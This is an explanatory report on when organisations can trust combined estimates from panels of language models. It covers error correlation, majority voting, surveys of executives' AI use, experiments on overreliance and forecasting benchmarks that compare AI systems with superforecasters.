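# When organisations should trust combined AI estimates in high-stakes decisions

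## What combining model estimates can and cannot do

Organisations now ask generative AI models, especially the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for forecasts, rankings, scores and recommendations. Some ask the same question several times, or ask several models, and combine the answers in the hope that the errors will cancel. In 1907 Francis Galton reported that the middle guess of a crowd at the weight of an ox came close to the truth, because people who guessed too high offset people who guessed too low. Model errors cancel in this way only under certain conditions, which an organisation needs to understand before it uses a combined estimate to decide on a loan, a diagnosis or a public contract.

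*Decision support* is model output that informs a choice for which a person or body remains responsible. A credit officer who reads a model's estimate of default risk and then grants or refuses the loan is using decision support. If the bank's software refuses the loan based on the estimate alone, the decision is automated. The distinction is less clear in practice, because an officer who always follows the estimate is still responsible for the decision but no longer exercises judgement. *Overreliance* means following a model's output when the user's own judgement or other evidence would have led to a better decision.

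A *panel of models* is several models, or several runs of one model, that answer the same question so that someone can combine their answers. *Aggregation* is the rule for combining them, such as a mean, a median or a majority vote. The type of panel matters a good deal because runs of one model share any errors from its training. Those runs can still give different numbers, since a language model chooses its words partly at random (a setting called temperature controls how much). Different models at least come from different makers, so they may share fewer errors.

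In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) asked three models to estimate a person's weight, a small object's weight or a product's price from photographs. The median of one answer from each model beat 68% of individual guesses on average. In one example, two models guessed a person's weight too low and the other guessed too high, so the median landed closer to the truth. Sampling the models repeatedly at various temperatures cost more and brought no significant improvement. The trial was small, with 100 images per task. A panel is most useful when, as in this trial, no single model is best on every task, because nobody could have named the best model beforehand.

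### Scoring a probability

Many estimates that organisations ask for are probabilities, and a single probability is hard to mark right or wrong. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the mean squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a supplier will deliver on time. Its score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the delivery is on time and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it is late. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25, so that is the least demanding *baseline* (the alternative that a panel must beat). The best single model and the current human process are harder baselines to beat.

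*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model gives each of ten deliveries a 70% chance of arriving on time and seven do, it is well calibrated. But its Brier score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49)/10 = 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time, because it did not distinguish the punctual deliveries from the late ones. A model that gave 90% to the seven punctual deliveries and 20% to the three late ones would score 0.019, even though its calibration is worse, since all the deliveries it gave 90% arrived on time.

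Under this score, an averaged forecast never does worse than its members do on average. If two models forecast 0.6 and 0.9 for an event that then happens, they score 0.16 and 0.01, an average of 0.085, while their averaged forecast of 0.75 gets a better score of 0.0625. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system, gives the general argument. The gain is larger when the members differ more. It equals the average squared distance of their forecasts from the mean, which is 0.0225 in this example. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applies the same calculation to panels of language models, where the gain is limited because leading models tend to give similar forecasts.

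The average is not guaranteed to beat the best member, here the model that answered 0.9. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, notes that research on human crowds has found ample evidence that a crowd beats its average member, but only some evidence that it beats its best. An organisation that already knows which of its models is best benefits from averaging only if the average beats that model.

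### What averaging does to error

Let n equally accurate models estimate the same quantity. Suppose each model's error is zero on average and has variance σ², and that the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. This is the *error correlation*, the degree to which models are wrong on the same cases and in the same direction. At ρ = 0 a miss by one model carries no information about the others, and at ρ = 1 they all miss together. The error of the average is the sum of the n errors divided by n. Its variance adds up n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², and divides the total by n²:

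Variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The part with n under it shrinks as the panel grows. The part σ²ρ stays, however many models join.

Setting this equal to σ²/m, the variance of an average of m independent models, and solving for m gives the *effective number of models*, the number of independent models that would reduce error as much as the actual panel does:

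Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For three models with ρ = 0.2, the effective number is 3/1.4, or about 2.1. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) measured an average ρ of 0.77 among three commercial models on forecasting questions, which gives 3/2.54, or about 1.2. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ.

| Error correlation | 3 models | 10 models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|
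| 0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | no ceiling |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Combining three models with independent errors reduces the standard deviation of the error by 42%, but by only 8% if the errors have a correlation of 0.77. Correlated errors also affect models other than language models. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examines 28 models that forecast infectious disease and puts the improvement from combining them at 34%, compared with the 97% that uncorrelated and unbiased errors would have given.

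The analysis so far assumed that errors are zero on average. If every model also has the same bias b, the mean squared error of the average becomes b² + σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n), and adding models does not reduce the b² term. For example, if a bridge will cost £100 million and three models estimate £70, £75 and £80 million, their average is £75 million. Adding a fourth model with the same bias will not correct the underestimate, and the close agreement between the three may well reassure readers. The three models in Spiro's study all overestimate the chance of a "yes", so their average does too. Only a comparison with known outcomes exposes this kind of bias, which is one reason for *validation*, which means checking that a model's output is accurate enough for a stated use before relying on it for that use.

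### What a vote adds

For questions with a right answer instead of a quantity, the usual rule is a majority vote, and the theory goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. Take three independent models that are each right 80% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. Five such models reach 94.2%. For an odd number n of models, each right with probability p, the general formula adds up every outcome in which more than half are right:

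P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k > n/2

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick the k models that are right. A majority vote can also be less accurate than a single model. By this formula, three independent models that are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35.2% of the time.

Models' average accuracy doesn't show whether combining their answers will help on a given question. For example, several models might each score 80 on a test of 100 questions. If each model has an independent 80% chance of getting each question right, a majority vote of three will score about 90. If all the models get the same 20 questions wrong, the vote will score 80 regardless of how many models are included.

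Real panels fall somewhere between, and theory puts a floor under their error. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the variance of the share of correct votes, which settles at p(1 − p)ρ as voters join and falls no further. A cleverer rule than the majority does not escape either. Under a standard statistical model of correlated answers, *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives the error that even the best possible rule retains with unlimited models:

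Error floor = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − p)/√ρ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are right 80% of the time the floor is about 3% at ρ = 0.2 and about 17% at ρ = 0.77. (In this formula ρ is the correlation between continuous scores assumed to lie behind the answers, so a correlation measured on right and wrong answers will not slot straight in.)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) shows how far a panel of models can fall short of independent voters. It gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Independent voters with the same error patterns would have produced a correct majority about 94% of the time. The panel did so 72.0% of the time, while the best single model scored 71.8%. Established methods that weight voters by their reliability closed at most 11% of the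 gap between the panel and independent voters. The panel's nine votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and all nine models were wrong on 51 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. However, the study defined the right answer as the majority view of 100 human annotators and sampled evenly across low, medium and high levels of human disagreement, so some of the "errors" are disagreements with the majority on items that divided the annotators.

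For the same reason, unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks. When three independent models that are each right 80% of the time agree, their answer is right 98.5% of the time. If Kohli's nine models had been independent, they would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed, but they were right 90.9% of the time. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) points out that the person reading the answers cannot tell a unanimously right panel from a unanimously wrong one. It also shows that a divided panel may be working well. Among twenty independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers dissent on about 61% of questions.

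Always siding with the dissenting model is also unwise. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) studied models that debate and then vote. Of its 1,754 questions, 686 ended in a two-to-one split, and the outvoted model was right in only 25.5% of those.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

In an October 2026 benchmark on Colombian law, a majority vote of fifteen models was less accurate than the best model alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,042 questions in ten areas of law, written by students and a legal team and reviewed by specialists. The models answered without internet access. On the 305 questions with four options, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 276 right (90.5%) and the majority vote got 257 (84.3%). The weakest model, Command R, got 57.7% right.

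The majority vote scored 84.3%, compared with an average of 74.6% for the fifteen models. It outscored eleven of them, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2 scored higher. Voting therefore helps anyone who would otherwise pick a model at random. Manrique and colleagues write that it does not help, which is true for anyone who already knows that Gemini is the strongest model on Colombian law.

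Fifteen independent models, each right 75% of the time, would still have done far better, producing a correct majority on about 98% of questions. In the benchmark, however, models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so an attractive wrong option could win the vote. Unequal skill also lowers the panel's accuracy, because each model gets one vote and Command R's counts as much as Gemini's.

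At least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but fifteen people picking at random among four options would include at least one right answer on 98.7% of questions (1 − 0.75¹⁵). Manrique and colleagues' interpretation that the collective in some sense "knows" the answer therefore seems too generous. The difficulty is identifying which answer is right, and a voting rule can use only the pattern of votes. Suppose that on two different questions the same eleven models choose B and the same four choose C, but B is correct for one question and C for the other. Any fixed rule gives the same verdict both times, so it is wrong at least once. To do better, the rule needs information from outside the votes.

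Past results can help an organisation decide how much weight to give each model. Douven fitted weights for fifteen models on 160 forecasting questions with known outcomes, then tested them on 94 questions that resolved after every model's training had ended. The weighted combinations had lower Brier scores than any individual model and than the unweighted mean and median. But 94 questions is a small test, and Kohli's attempts to weight voters were much less successful. Weighting by past results may therefore improve a panel's estimates, but it isn't guaranteed to.

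The multiple-choice scores overstate the models' ability. When questions required a written answer, no model averaged above 0.451 on a scale of factual correctness from 0 to 1, and only about half of the legal norms the models cited were correct. A few of the hardest multiple-choice items were unfair, because some referred to a document the models never received and one contained a mistake.

### Thirty answers from one small model

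Combining should work better for numerical estimates than for choices between options, because an estimate that is too high and one that is too low can cancel out even if neither is right. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested this on Fermi problems, which are questions nobody can look up, such as how much coffee the participants at a conference drank, and which people estimate by multiplying rough factors together. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 such questions from fifteen open-weight models, whose makers publish the files needed to run them. The models had 3 to 72 billion parameters, which is small to middling by current standards. Each team was two to thirty runs of one model, and the researchers combined its answers with a geometric mean, which averages powers of ten. They also measured error in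 powers of ten, so an answer ten times too high is off by one.

They then split each error into two parts: the model's average error on that question, which all of its runs share, and the run's deviation from that average. For the median model, the shared part made up 0.906 of the variance in error across questions. With ρ = 0.906 in the formula above, thirty runs are equivalent to 1.1 independent ones. Combining thirty runs reduced error by a median of 1.7%, and by at most 5.4%, compared with a single run. If the shared part had been zero on every question, the reduction would have been between 74% and 79%.

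The runs were independent in the usual sense. Given a model's average on a question, one run's deviation from that average did not help predict another's. But the average itself was wrong, as in the bridge estimate, and the bias differed from question to question. All fifteen models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, though this pattern explained only about 17% of the shared error.

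Fortuna and Bertalanič tried several ways to reduce the error that a team's runs share. Raising the temperature spread the answers more widely but changed the team's error by about 1% at most. Letting the runs read one another's answers and revise their own reduced disagreement within a team by 93% but did not change the shared error, so a consensus reached by discussion may not be a sign of accuracy. Combining five different models of similar accuracy did reduce error, by 6.6% compared with those models' own teams. But none of the 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than a team made up only of the most accurate model.

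### From small models to large ones

This experiment may have little relevance to an organisation buying access to a leading model today. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested no frontier models (the most capable ones on sale), switched extended reasoning off and capped the length of answers. They tested only four models with more than 15 billion parameters and decline to draw conclusions about scale. The models were also poor at the task, with a single answer coming within a factor of about three of the truth on only 12% to 34% of the questions.

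At least one larger model, however, behaves in much the same way on repeated runs. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 with the search service Perplexity lowered the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.142, or by 6.6%. The small models' 1.7% gain refers to absolute errors, whereas the Brier score squares them. In squared terms, the small models' shared part of 0.906 implies that ten runs remove about 8.5% of the variance, so the larger model gained no more from repetition than they did. By the same arithmetic, unlimited runs of GPT-5.1 would lower its score only to about 0.141. Some of the remaining error comes from chance in the events themselves, which no forecaster can remove.

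Different large models also share errors, perhaps more than small ones do. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three competing companies, were right 92% of the time on average, against 66% for five small open-weight models. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, against 0.20 for the small models, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges and the five to 2.8. Kohli cites a study of more than 350 models that also found them making the same mistakes. The direction of the small-model result therefore carries over to large models better than its size does. The size varies with the task and the models, so an organisation would have to measure it on its own questions.

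Small and frontier models had almost unrelated errors in the same data, with a correlation of 0.07. When Hossain and colleagues added the five small models to six frontier ones, the effective number of independent models rose from 1.9 to 3.8. The extra independence did not make up for the weaker members, so the vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the vote of the three strongest. On a second dataset, where the small models were nearly as accurate as the large ones, the mixed panel had the best vote at 71.3%, though the three frontier models averaged 71% individually.

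## Managers who consult a chatbot before deciding

Researchers assembled the panels described so far and recorded every answer, but inside an organisation a model's output can influence a decision without anyone recording it. An executive may ask a chatbot about a proposed acquisition and tell nobody. An analyst may draft a sales forecast with a chatbot's help and send it to a director, who then relies on a model without knowing it. Some organisations instead adopt a system formally and give it a set role, such as ranking suppliers before a committee meets.

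Employers cannot see much of their workers' private AI use. Only 28% of workers who use AI at work rely on a platform that their company or team shares, according to an Acceleration Agency report that HCAMag describes in *Many workers fear AI dependency more than job loss*. Poor analysis can also spread among staff. The Next Web, in *Harvard Business Review warns AI 'workslop' is rotting companies from the inside*, relays two articles on companies where low-quality AI output piles up and employees lose time redoing it. If the same chatbot drafted matching forecasts for two departments, a director may mistake their agreement for confirmation.

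Executives also report that formal adoption is common. The software company SAS commissioned a survey of 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries, which Semafor (2026) reported in *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds*. Nearly 90% said that AI agents, systems that carry out several steps of a task on their own, play some role in their organisation's decisions. That role could range from collecting figures to choosing the supplier. In *Who Does What?*, Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026) reviewed 113 papers on decisions that people make with language models and found 17 different ways of dividing the work. When they tried these on real clinical cases, the role they gave the model could change its answers, so an organisation that reports only "using AI for decisions" has left out an important detail, the role the AI plays.

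### What managers report

Many of the most striking survey figures come from companies with something to sell. Confluent, which sells software for moving data in real time, hired the research agency 3Gem to survey 200 leaders of British private companies in the second half of 2025, according to CMOtech UK. ITPro's *Swamped with decisions to make, managers turn to AI* reports that 62% said they use AI to make most of their decisions, and 46% said they now rely on it more than on colleagues' advice. About a quarter use it for hiring and firing. When AI's recommendation conflicts with their own judgement, 70% second-guess themselves, which may be sensible, since a conflicting estimate is a good reason to check one's own.

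The 62% figure depends heavily on its wording. Confluent's web page for the report, *Quick Thinking 2.0*, describes these leaders as people who "use AI to make their decisions", without the word "majority". A chief executive who asks a chatbot about one decision a month could truthfully agree with that version, but not with the one that includes "majority". According to the same page, 59% still frequently rely on gut instinct. Even if the 200 were a random sample of British leaders, sampling error alone would be about seven percentage points either way.

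The market research company GWI asked British business leaders what happens when AI output is wrong. ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* gives the results but no sample size. Of the leaders surveyed, 56% had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many major decisions they made or how often a human analyst would have misled them. Only 29% verify AI output "most of the time", and 31% check it occasionally. Some (36%) check one AI tool against another, which is a weak test because leading models share many of their errors. The leaders also disagreed about who is responsible when a decision goes wrong: 34% said responsibility is shared, 23% named the organisation, 22% the AI provider and 20% the employee who used the output.

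Charter, a research and media company that covers work, surveyed 5,002 American office workers in August 2026. The Russian news agency Prime (2026) relayed the results from Axios. Among the 503 executives, 32.8% said they trust AI more than their own judgement, as did 34.8% of the 1,547 managers and 16.3% of the 2,952 other employees. The difference between executives and managers is within sampling error, but the difference between either group and other employees is not. Charter's analysts suggest that executives are under pressure to answer many questions quickly, and AI at least helps with speed. All the respondents already used AI at work, so the share among executives in general is presumably lower. The survey measured stated trust, not whether executives follow AI's advice on important decisions.

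### What these surveys can establish

Commercial surveys show that consulting AI is common among their respondents, but not how often it changed a decision or whether it improved the decision. Similar questions also get very different answers. The software company SAP found that 74% of executives were more confident in AI than in colleagues or friends for business advice (Fortune, 2025), while in Confluent's survey 46% relied on AI more than on colleagues.

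Executives may also exaggerate. In *C-Suite Leaders Admit Overstating Confidence in Their AI Strategy* (2026), a survey of 300 executives at large American companies by KUNGFU.AI and Wakefield Research, 74% said they had projected more confidence in their company's AI strategy than they felt. KUNGFU.AI is an AI consulting firm, so it too has a commercial interest in the subject.

A more basic problem is that some respondents may not be executives. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, cite an estimate that impostors can make up as much as 80% of respondents when an online survey pays people from a narrow group such as senior executives. They surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, mostly through panels run by central banks. The American and British panels recruit by telephone, confirm each person's position and pay nothing.

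Between November 2025 and January 2026, these executives reported how long they personally use AI in a typical working week. Of them, 28% said they did not use it at all, 41% said they used it for up to an hour, 24% for one to five hours and 7% for more than five hours. The average was about 1.5 hours overall and 1.4 hours in Britain.

This is the best figure to compare with Confluent's, and the two surveys partly agree. About 25% of the British executives on the Bank of England's panel did not use AI at all. *Can AI Make Executive Decisions?* (Associations Now, 2026) puts the share in Confluent's survey at 18%. The surveys differ on how much the others use it. It is hard to see how most leaders could make most of their decisions with AI in 1.4 hours a week, unless each consultation takes a few minutes or "using AI" includes glancing at a summary.

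However, hours of use are an imperfect measure of AI's influence. An executive can settle a large contract after a two-minute exchange with a chatbot, and executives' own hours leave out the analysis their staff prepared with AI. Last winter's figures also probably understate current use, because the British average rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours in less than a year.

Managers can also trust AI highly while using it little. In an earlier column on the central-bank data, Charter warned that the people most accountable for AI's results often have the least experience using it. Its later survey suggests that many of them trust it.

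Usage logs don't depend on self-reporting. For its *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report*, Microsoft (2026) analysed more than 100,000 conversations with its Copilot assistant and found that 49% supported "cognitive work", such as analysing information, evaluating and solving problems. But the conversations were with workers in general, not just managers, and logs cannot show what someone decided afterwards.

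### Why pilots do or do not become routine

Many more organisations try AI than build it into how they make decisions. WisdomAI (2026), which sells AI analytics, surveyed more than 200 data and technology leaders at large North American organisations. It found that 93% were using or trying AI in analytics, but only 7% had deployed it across the enterprise. Only 19% were very confident in its answers.

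Saup, Asghar and colleagues (2026), in *From pilots to decision systems*, studied what happens in between. They interviewed 27 executives at one global group of brands and compared the interviews with internal documents and industry reports. The group's use of generative AI passed through four stages:

1. Awareness and exploration
2. Experimentation and pilots
3. Formal adoption and integration
4. Institutionalisation and transformation

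An output had to pass what the researchers call admission gates before it could enter formal deliberation. These gates concern its quality, provenance, explainability and accountability. For example, before a board relies on a chatbot's forecast of demand for a new shoe, someone should know whether such forecasts have been accurate, which data this one used, why it came out high or low, and who will answer for it. A pilot can go well without settling these questions, because nobody has yet committed a budget based on the result. Even a forecast that impresses everyone in the trial may be left out of the board papers because no manager is willing to sign for it.

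The executives also described more ordinary obstacles. Some managers did not know what the tools could do or how to phrase a request. The company's data was not always ready, its AI strategy was unclear, and people worried about fabricated answers, privacy and intellectual property. Progress came from early successes, training, secure platforms, a dedicated budget and leaders who pushed for adoption.

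The study covers executives at only one company, so it cannot establish how most organisations behave. It explains how an output comes to be accepted, but not whether it should have been. Companies can also weaken their checks under pressure. In the KUNGFU.AI survey, nearly four in five executives said that their company had shortened or overlooked testing to move faster. Yet checks do sometimes work, as 88% said that concerns about governance, risk or ethics had delayed or stopped a project that looked profitable.

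### Forecasting Nvidia's share price

In *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (*Harvard Business Review*, 2025), Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders tested how consulting ChatGPT affected managers' judgement. Nearly 300 managers and executives each saw a recent chart of the chipmaker Nvidia's share price, which had risen steeply, and privately forecast the price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned some to discuss the question in small groups without AI and the others to consult ChatGPT without talking to their peers. Everyone then made a second forecast.

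In *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, Çelebi (2025) reports that executives who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to peers lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the second forecasts proved less accurate than the first among the ChatGPT users and more accurate among the peer groups.

ChatGPT users also became more likely to give a price with decimals, while the peer groups became less likely to. The researchers took decimals as a sign of overconfidence, but this is a rough sign because an executive may copy $142.37 from a chatbot without becoming more certain of it.

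The accuracy result depends on the price of one share at the end of one month. Suppose both groups began with an average forecast of $140. ChatGPT users would then have moved to $145.11 and peer groups to $137.80.

| Price after a month | Error of first forecasts | Error after ChatGPT | Error after peer discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $130 | $10.00 | $15.11 | $7.80 |
| $150 | $10.00 | $4.89 | $12.20 |

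If the price ends at $130, discussion appears to help and ChatGPT appears to do harm, but at $150 the same behaviour would lead to the opposite conclusion. Going by these averages, the price only had to finish more than $1.10 below the first forecasts to produce the experiment's result. Nearly 300 people forecast the same price, so the experiment provided many reactions to ChatGPT's advice but only one market outcome to test that advice against.

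The change in optimism is better evidence because it does not depend on how the share price later moved. Random assignment makes it reasonable to attribute the $7.31 gap between the groups to the kind of consultation they had. But the ChatGPT users also missed the discussion, and nobody was assigned to reconsider alone, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gap came from ChatGPT itself.

Parra-Moyano and colleagues offer several explanations. ChatGPT may have extended the upward trend, executives may have trusted its detailed answers too much, and access to it may have made them feel they knew more than they did. The researchers also suggest that ChatGPT lacks the unease people feel when a price soars, and that people in a group don't want to look naive. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. The researchers recommend combining AI with human discussion, which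 seems sensible, but no group in the experiment did both.

Independent evidence supports the idea that ChatGPT extended the trend. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) used language models to forecast short-term returns from past returns and price charts. Returns on individual shares tend to reverse, but the models' forecasts extended recent trends, and this tendency was hard to eliminate. The forecasts were also too optimistic overall, and their confidence intervals were too narrow.

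The version of ChatGPT in the Nvidia experiment had no live market data, which current chatbots can usually search for, so the result may not fully apply today. But live data may not be enough if the bias comes from the way models read a price history. A panel of models would not remove the bias either if they all share it.

### Who benefits from advice

Share prices are an unusual test of management, and evidence from real businesses is more mixed. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2023) ran a five-month field experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Some could message an adviser built on GPT-4 over WhatsApp, and the rest received a standard business guide. On average the adviser made no difference to business results. But owners whose businesses were already doing well gained about 15%, while those whose businesses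 were doing badly lost about 8%, a harm that an organisation looking only at the average would have missed. One plausible reason for the difference is that general business advice is only useful to someone who can tell which parts of it fit.

Fortune (2023) reported an experiment with more than 750 Boston Consulting Group consultants in which ChatGPT-4 improved performance on some tasks and worsened it on others.

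The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of people or AI alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Combinations tended to do well where people alone were better than the AI, and badly where the AI was better.

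Suppose a model judges 90 of 100 loan applications correctly and a credit officer, working alone, judges 80 correctly. When the officer can see the model's answers, they overrule it 15 times, correcting 5 mistakes and changing 10 right answers to wrong ones. Together they get 90 + 5 − 10 = 85. If the bank compares this only with the officer's 80, it may regard the model as a success and miss that the model would have done better without the officer.

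The pooled experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so few of them involved the chatbots that managers consult now. The Nvidia experiment is more recent and fits the finding that combining people with AI tends to work poorly for decisions. But it compared executives' forecasts with their own earlier ones and with their peers', not with ChatGPT's alone, so it cannot show whether the executives would have done better by copying ChatGPT's answer.

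### Following wrong advice

Researchers at the Wharton School measured overreliance more directly, by having an AI give wrong answers on purpose. Their experiments involved 1,372 people and about 10,000 trials. Sneider (2026) reports in *AI-Augmented Executive Decision-Making* that participants followed the wrong advice 80% of the time, and that access to the AI made them more confident even though half of its answers were wrong.

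The 80% includes some participants who would have got the question wrong anyway and lost nothing by following the AI, so it is not quite a rate of overreliance. The experiments also differed from ordinary use because the AI was wrong half the time, which gave participants many chances to notice its errors. A chatbot that is wrong once in twenty answers deserves more trust, but its users get less practice at catching mistakes.

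People who like AI may be worse at catching its errors. In a Lancaster University study described by ITPro, people tried to tell real faces from synthetic ones with guidance from either an AI or a human. Those with more positive attitudes towards AI were less able to tell the difference, but only when the guidance came from AI. Judging faces is very different from judging an acquisition, but if the pattern holds in business, executives who trust AI above their own judgement are poorly placed to review its output. That would be a problem for any legal duty of human oversight.

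High stakes may make people more careful. A Microsoft researcher told Fortune (2025) that, in the company's survey-based study, people who saw a task as low-stakes might not review AI output as critically. This is mildly reassuring about major decisions, but they usually rest on minor tasks. Before a board votes on an acquisition, someone has summarised the contracts, cleaned the accounts and chosen the comparable deals, and may have seen each task as routine.

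An organisation can find out whether its managers rely too much on a chatbot by having them write down their estimates before they consult it, as the executives in the Nvidia experiment did. Without that first estimate, reviewers can later compare the final decision with the outcome, but not with what the manager would have decided alone.

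## Forecasting panels compared with expert human forecasters

The Nvidia experiment had only one outcome, whereas forecasting tournaments have dozens or thousands. Tournaments are also *prospective tests*, meaning the organisers record every forecast before anyone knows the answer. Some include people with long records of forecasting well. Tournaments therefore offer the best evidence on whether a panel of models can match expert judgement about future events, at least for the kinds of question used in them.

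### Twelve models and 925 people

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison, now mostly of historical interest because its models are long out of date. It used 31 yes/no questions on topics from conflict in the Middle East to interest rates and literary prizes. The questions came from a tournament held from October 2023 to January 2024 on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. Within 48 hours of each question opening, the researchers put it three times to each of twelve models, from GPT-4 down to models with 7 billion parameters. The panel's forecast was the median of all the answers, and the human crowd's forecast was the Metaculus median at about the same time. A total of 925 people made at least one forecast in the tournament.

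The panel's Brier score was 0.20 and the human crowd's was 0.19. The difference had a p-value of 0.85, meaning that two equally accurate crowds would differ by at least this much 85% of the time. This is no evidence that either crowd was better, but it doesn't show that they were equal. Scores varied from question to question, with a standard deviation of 0.12 for the panel and 0.19 for the humans, so the standard error of the difference is √((0.12² + 0.19²)/31), or about 0.04. The data therefore fit anything from a panel that is 0.07 better than the crowd to one that is 0.09 worse. The human crowd was only 0.06 better than a forecaster who answers 50% to everything, and this test could easily have missed a gap of that size.

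Schoenegger and colleagues also ran a test designed to show equality, which the two crowds passed. But the test counted any difference in score below 0.081 as equal, a margin they acknowledge is wide. With scores this variable, the same kind of comparison would need about 1,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.02.

GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, better than both crowds, although with so few questions its lead over the human crowd may be due to chance. The models' forecasts also leaned towards "yes", averaging 57% when only 14 of the 31 events (45%) happened.

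### How ForecastBench scores a forecast

ForecastBench, an ongoing competition run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks far more questions. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) introduced it with an initial set of 1,000 questions and compared the models with the general public and with *superforecasters*, people who have consistently done well in forecasting tournaments. Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4 Turbo, did only about as well as the median of the public's forecasts. Epoch AI, a research organisation, points out that the models cannot have learned the outcomes in training, because nobody knows them when the models answer.

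Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked through the benchmark's published code to show how it produces a score:

1. The Institute assembles 500 questions. Half are *market questions* from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and INFER, where traders or forecasters have already put a probability on the event. The other half are *dataset questions*, which software generates from templates and public data, such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts.
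2. Each market question comes with the current market price (or crowd forecast), and entrants submit their own forecasts ten days later. Their systems may search the web, use other tools or combine models.
3. Once the outcome is known, the benchmark calculates the entrant's Brier score and subtracts a measure of the question's difficulty. For a market question, this is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due.
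4. The benchmark averages these adjusted scores, converts them to an index on which higher is better, and gives market and dataset questions equal weight in the overall result.

Scores are adjusted for difficulty because entrants join at different times and answer different questions, and someone who got easy questions would otherwise look skilled. Suppose a market gives an event an 80% chance and it happens, so the market scores 0.04. An entrant who said 90% scores 0.01, and subtracting the market's score gives an adjusted score of −0.03. An entrant who also said 80% gets an adjusted score of zero. A negative adjusted score therefore means the entrant was more accurate than the market.

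The human baseline comes from 39 superforecasters, who answered one set of questions on 21 July 2024. On the set's 57 resolved market questions, they scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. Those 57 questions count as much toward their overall result as 521 dataset questions.

### The claim of parity

By July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In tests of whether each system was less accurate than the superforecasters, the leading system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, while entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values of about 0.15. None of these is low enough to rule out equal accuracy, but 0.15 gives some reason to suspect that the xAI and Google DeepMind systems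 were still slightly less accurate.

AI systems had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. Cassi's system was the first to rank above them on market questions as well, which the Institute considers a better test of human-like skill. Dataset questions favour a system that can look up a lot of data and calculate how often something happens, whereas market questions often require judgement about a one-off event.

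Cassi's system generates sub-questions and search queries, retrieves recent material and filters it for relevance. Several models then make forecasts, and another language model analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability, instead of a mean or median being taken. ForecastBench scores only this final probability, so its scores cannot show how much of Cassi's accuracy comes from combining models and how much from its research.

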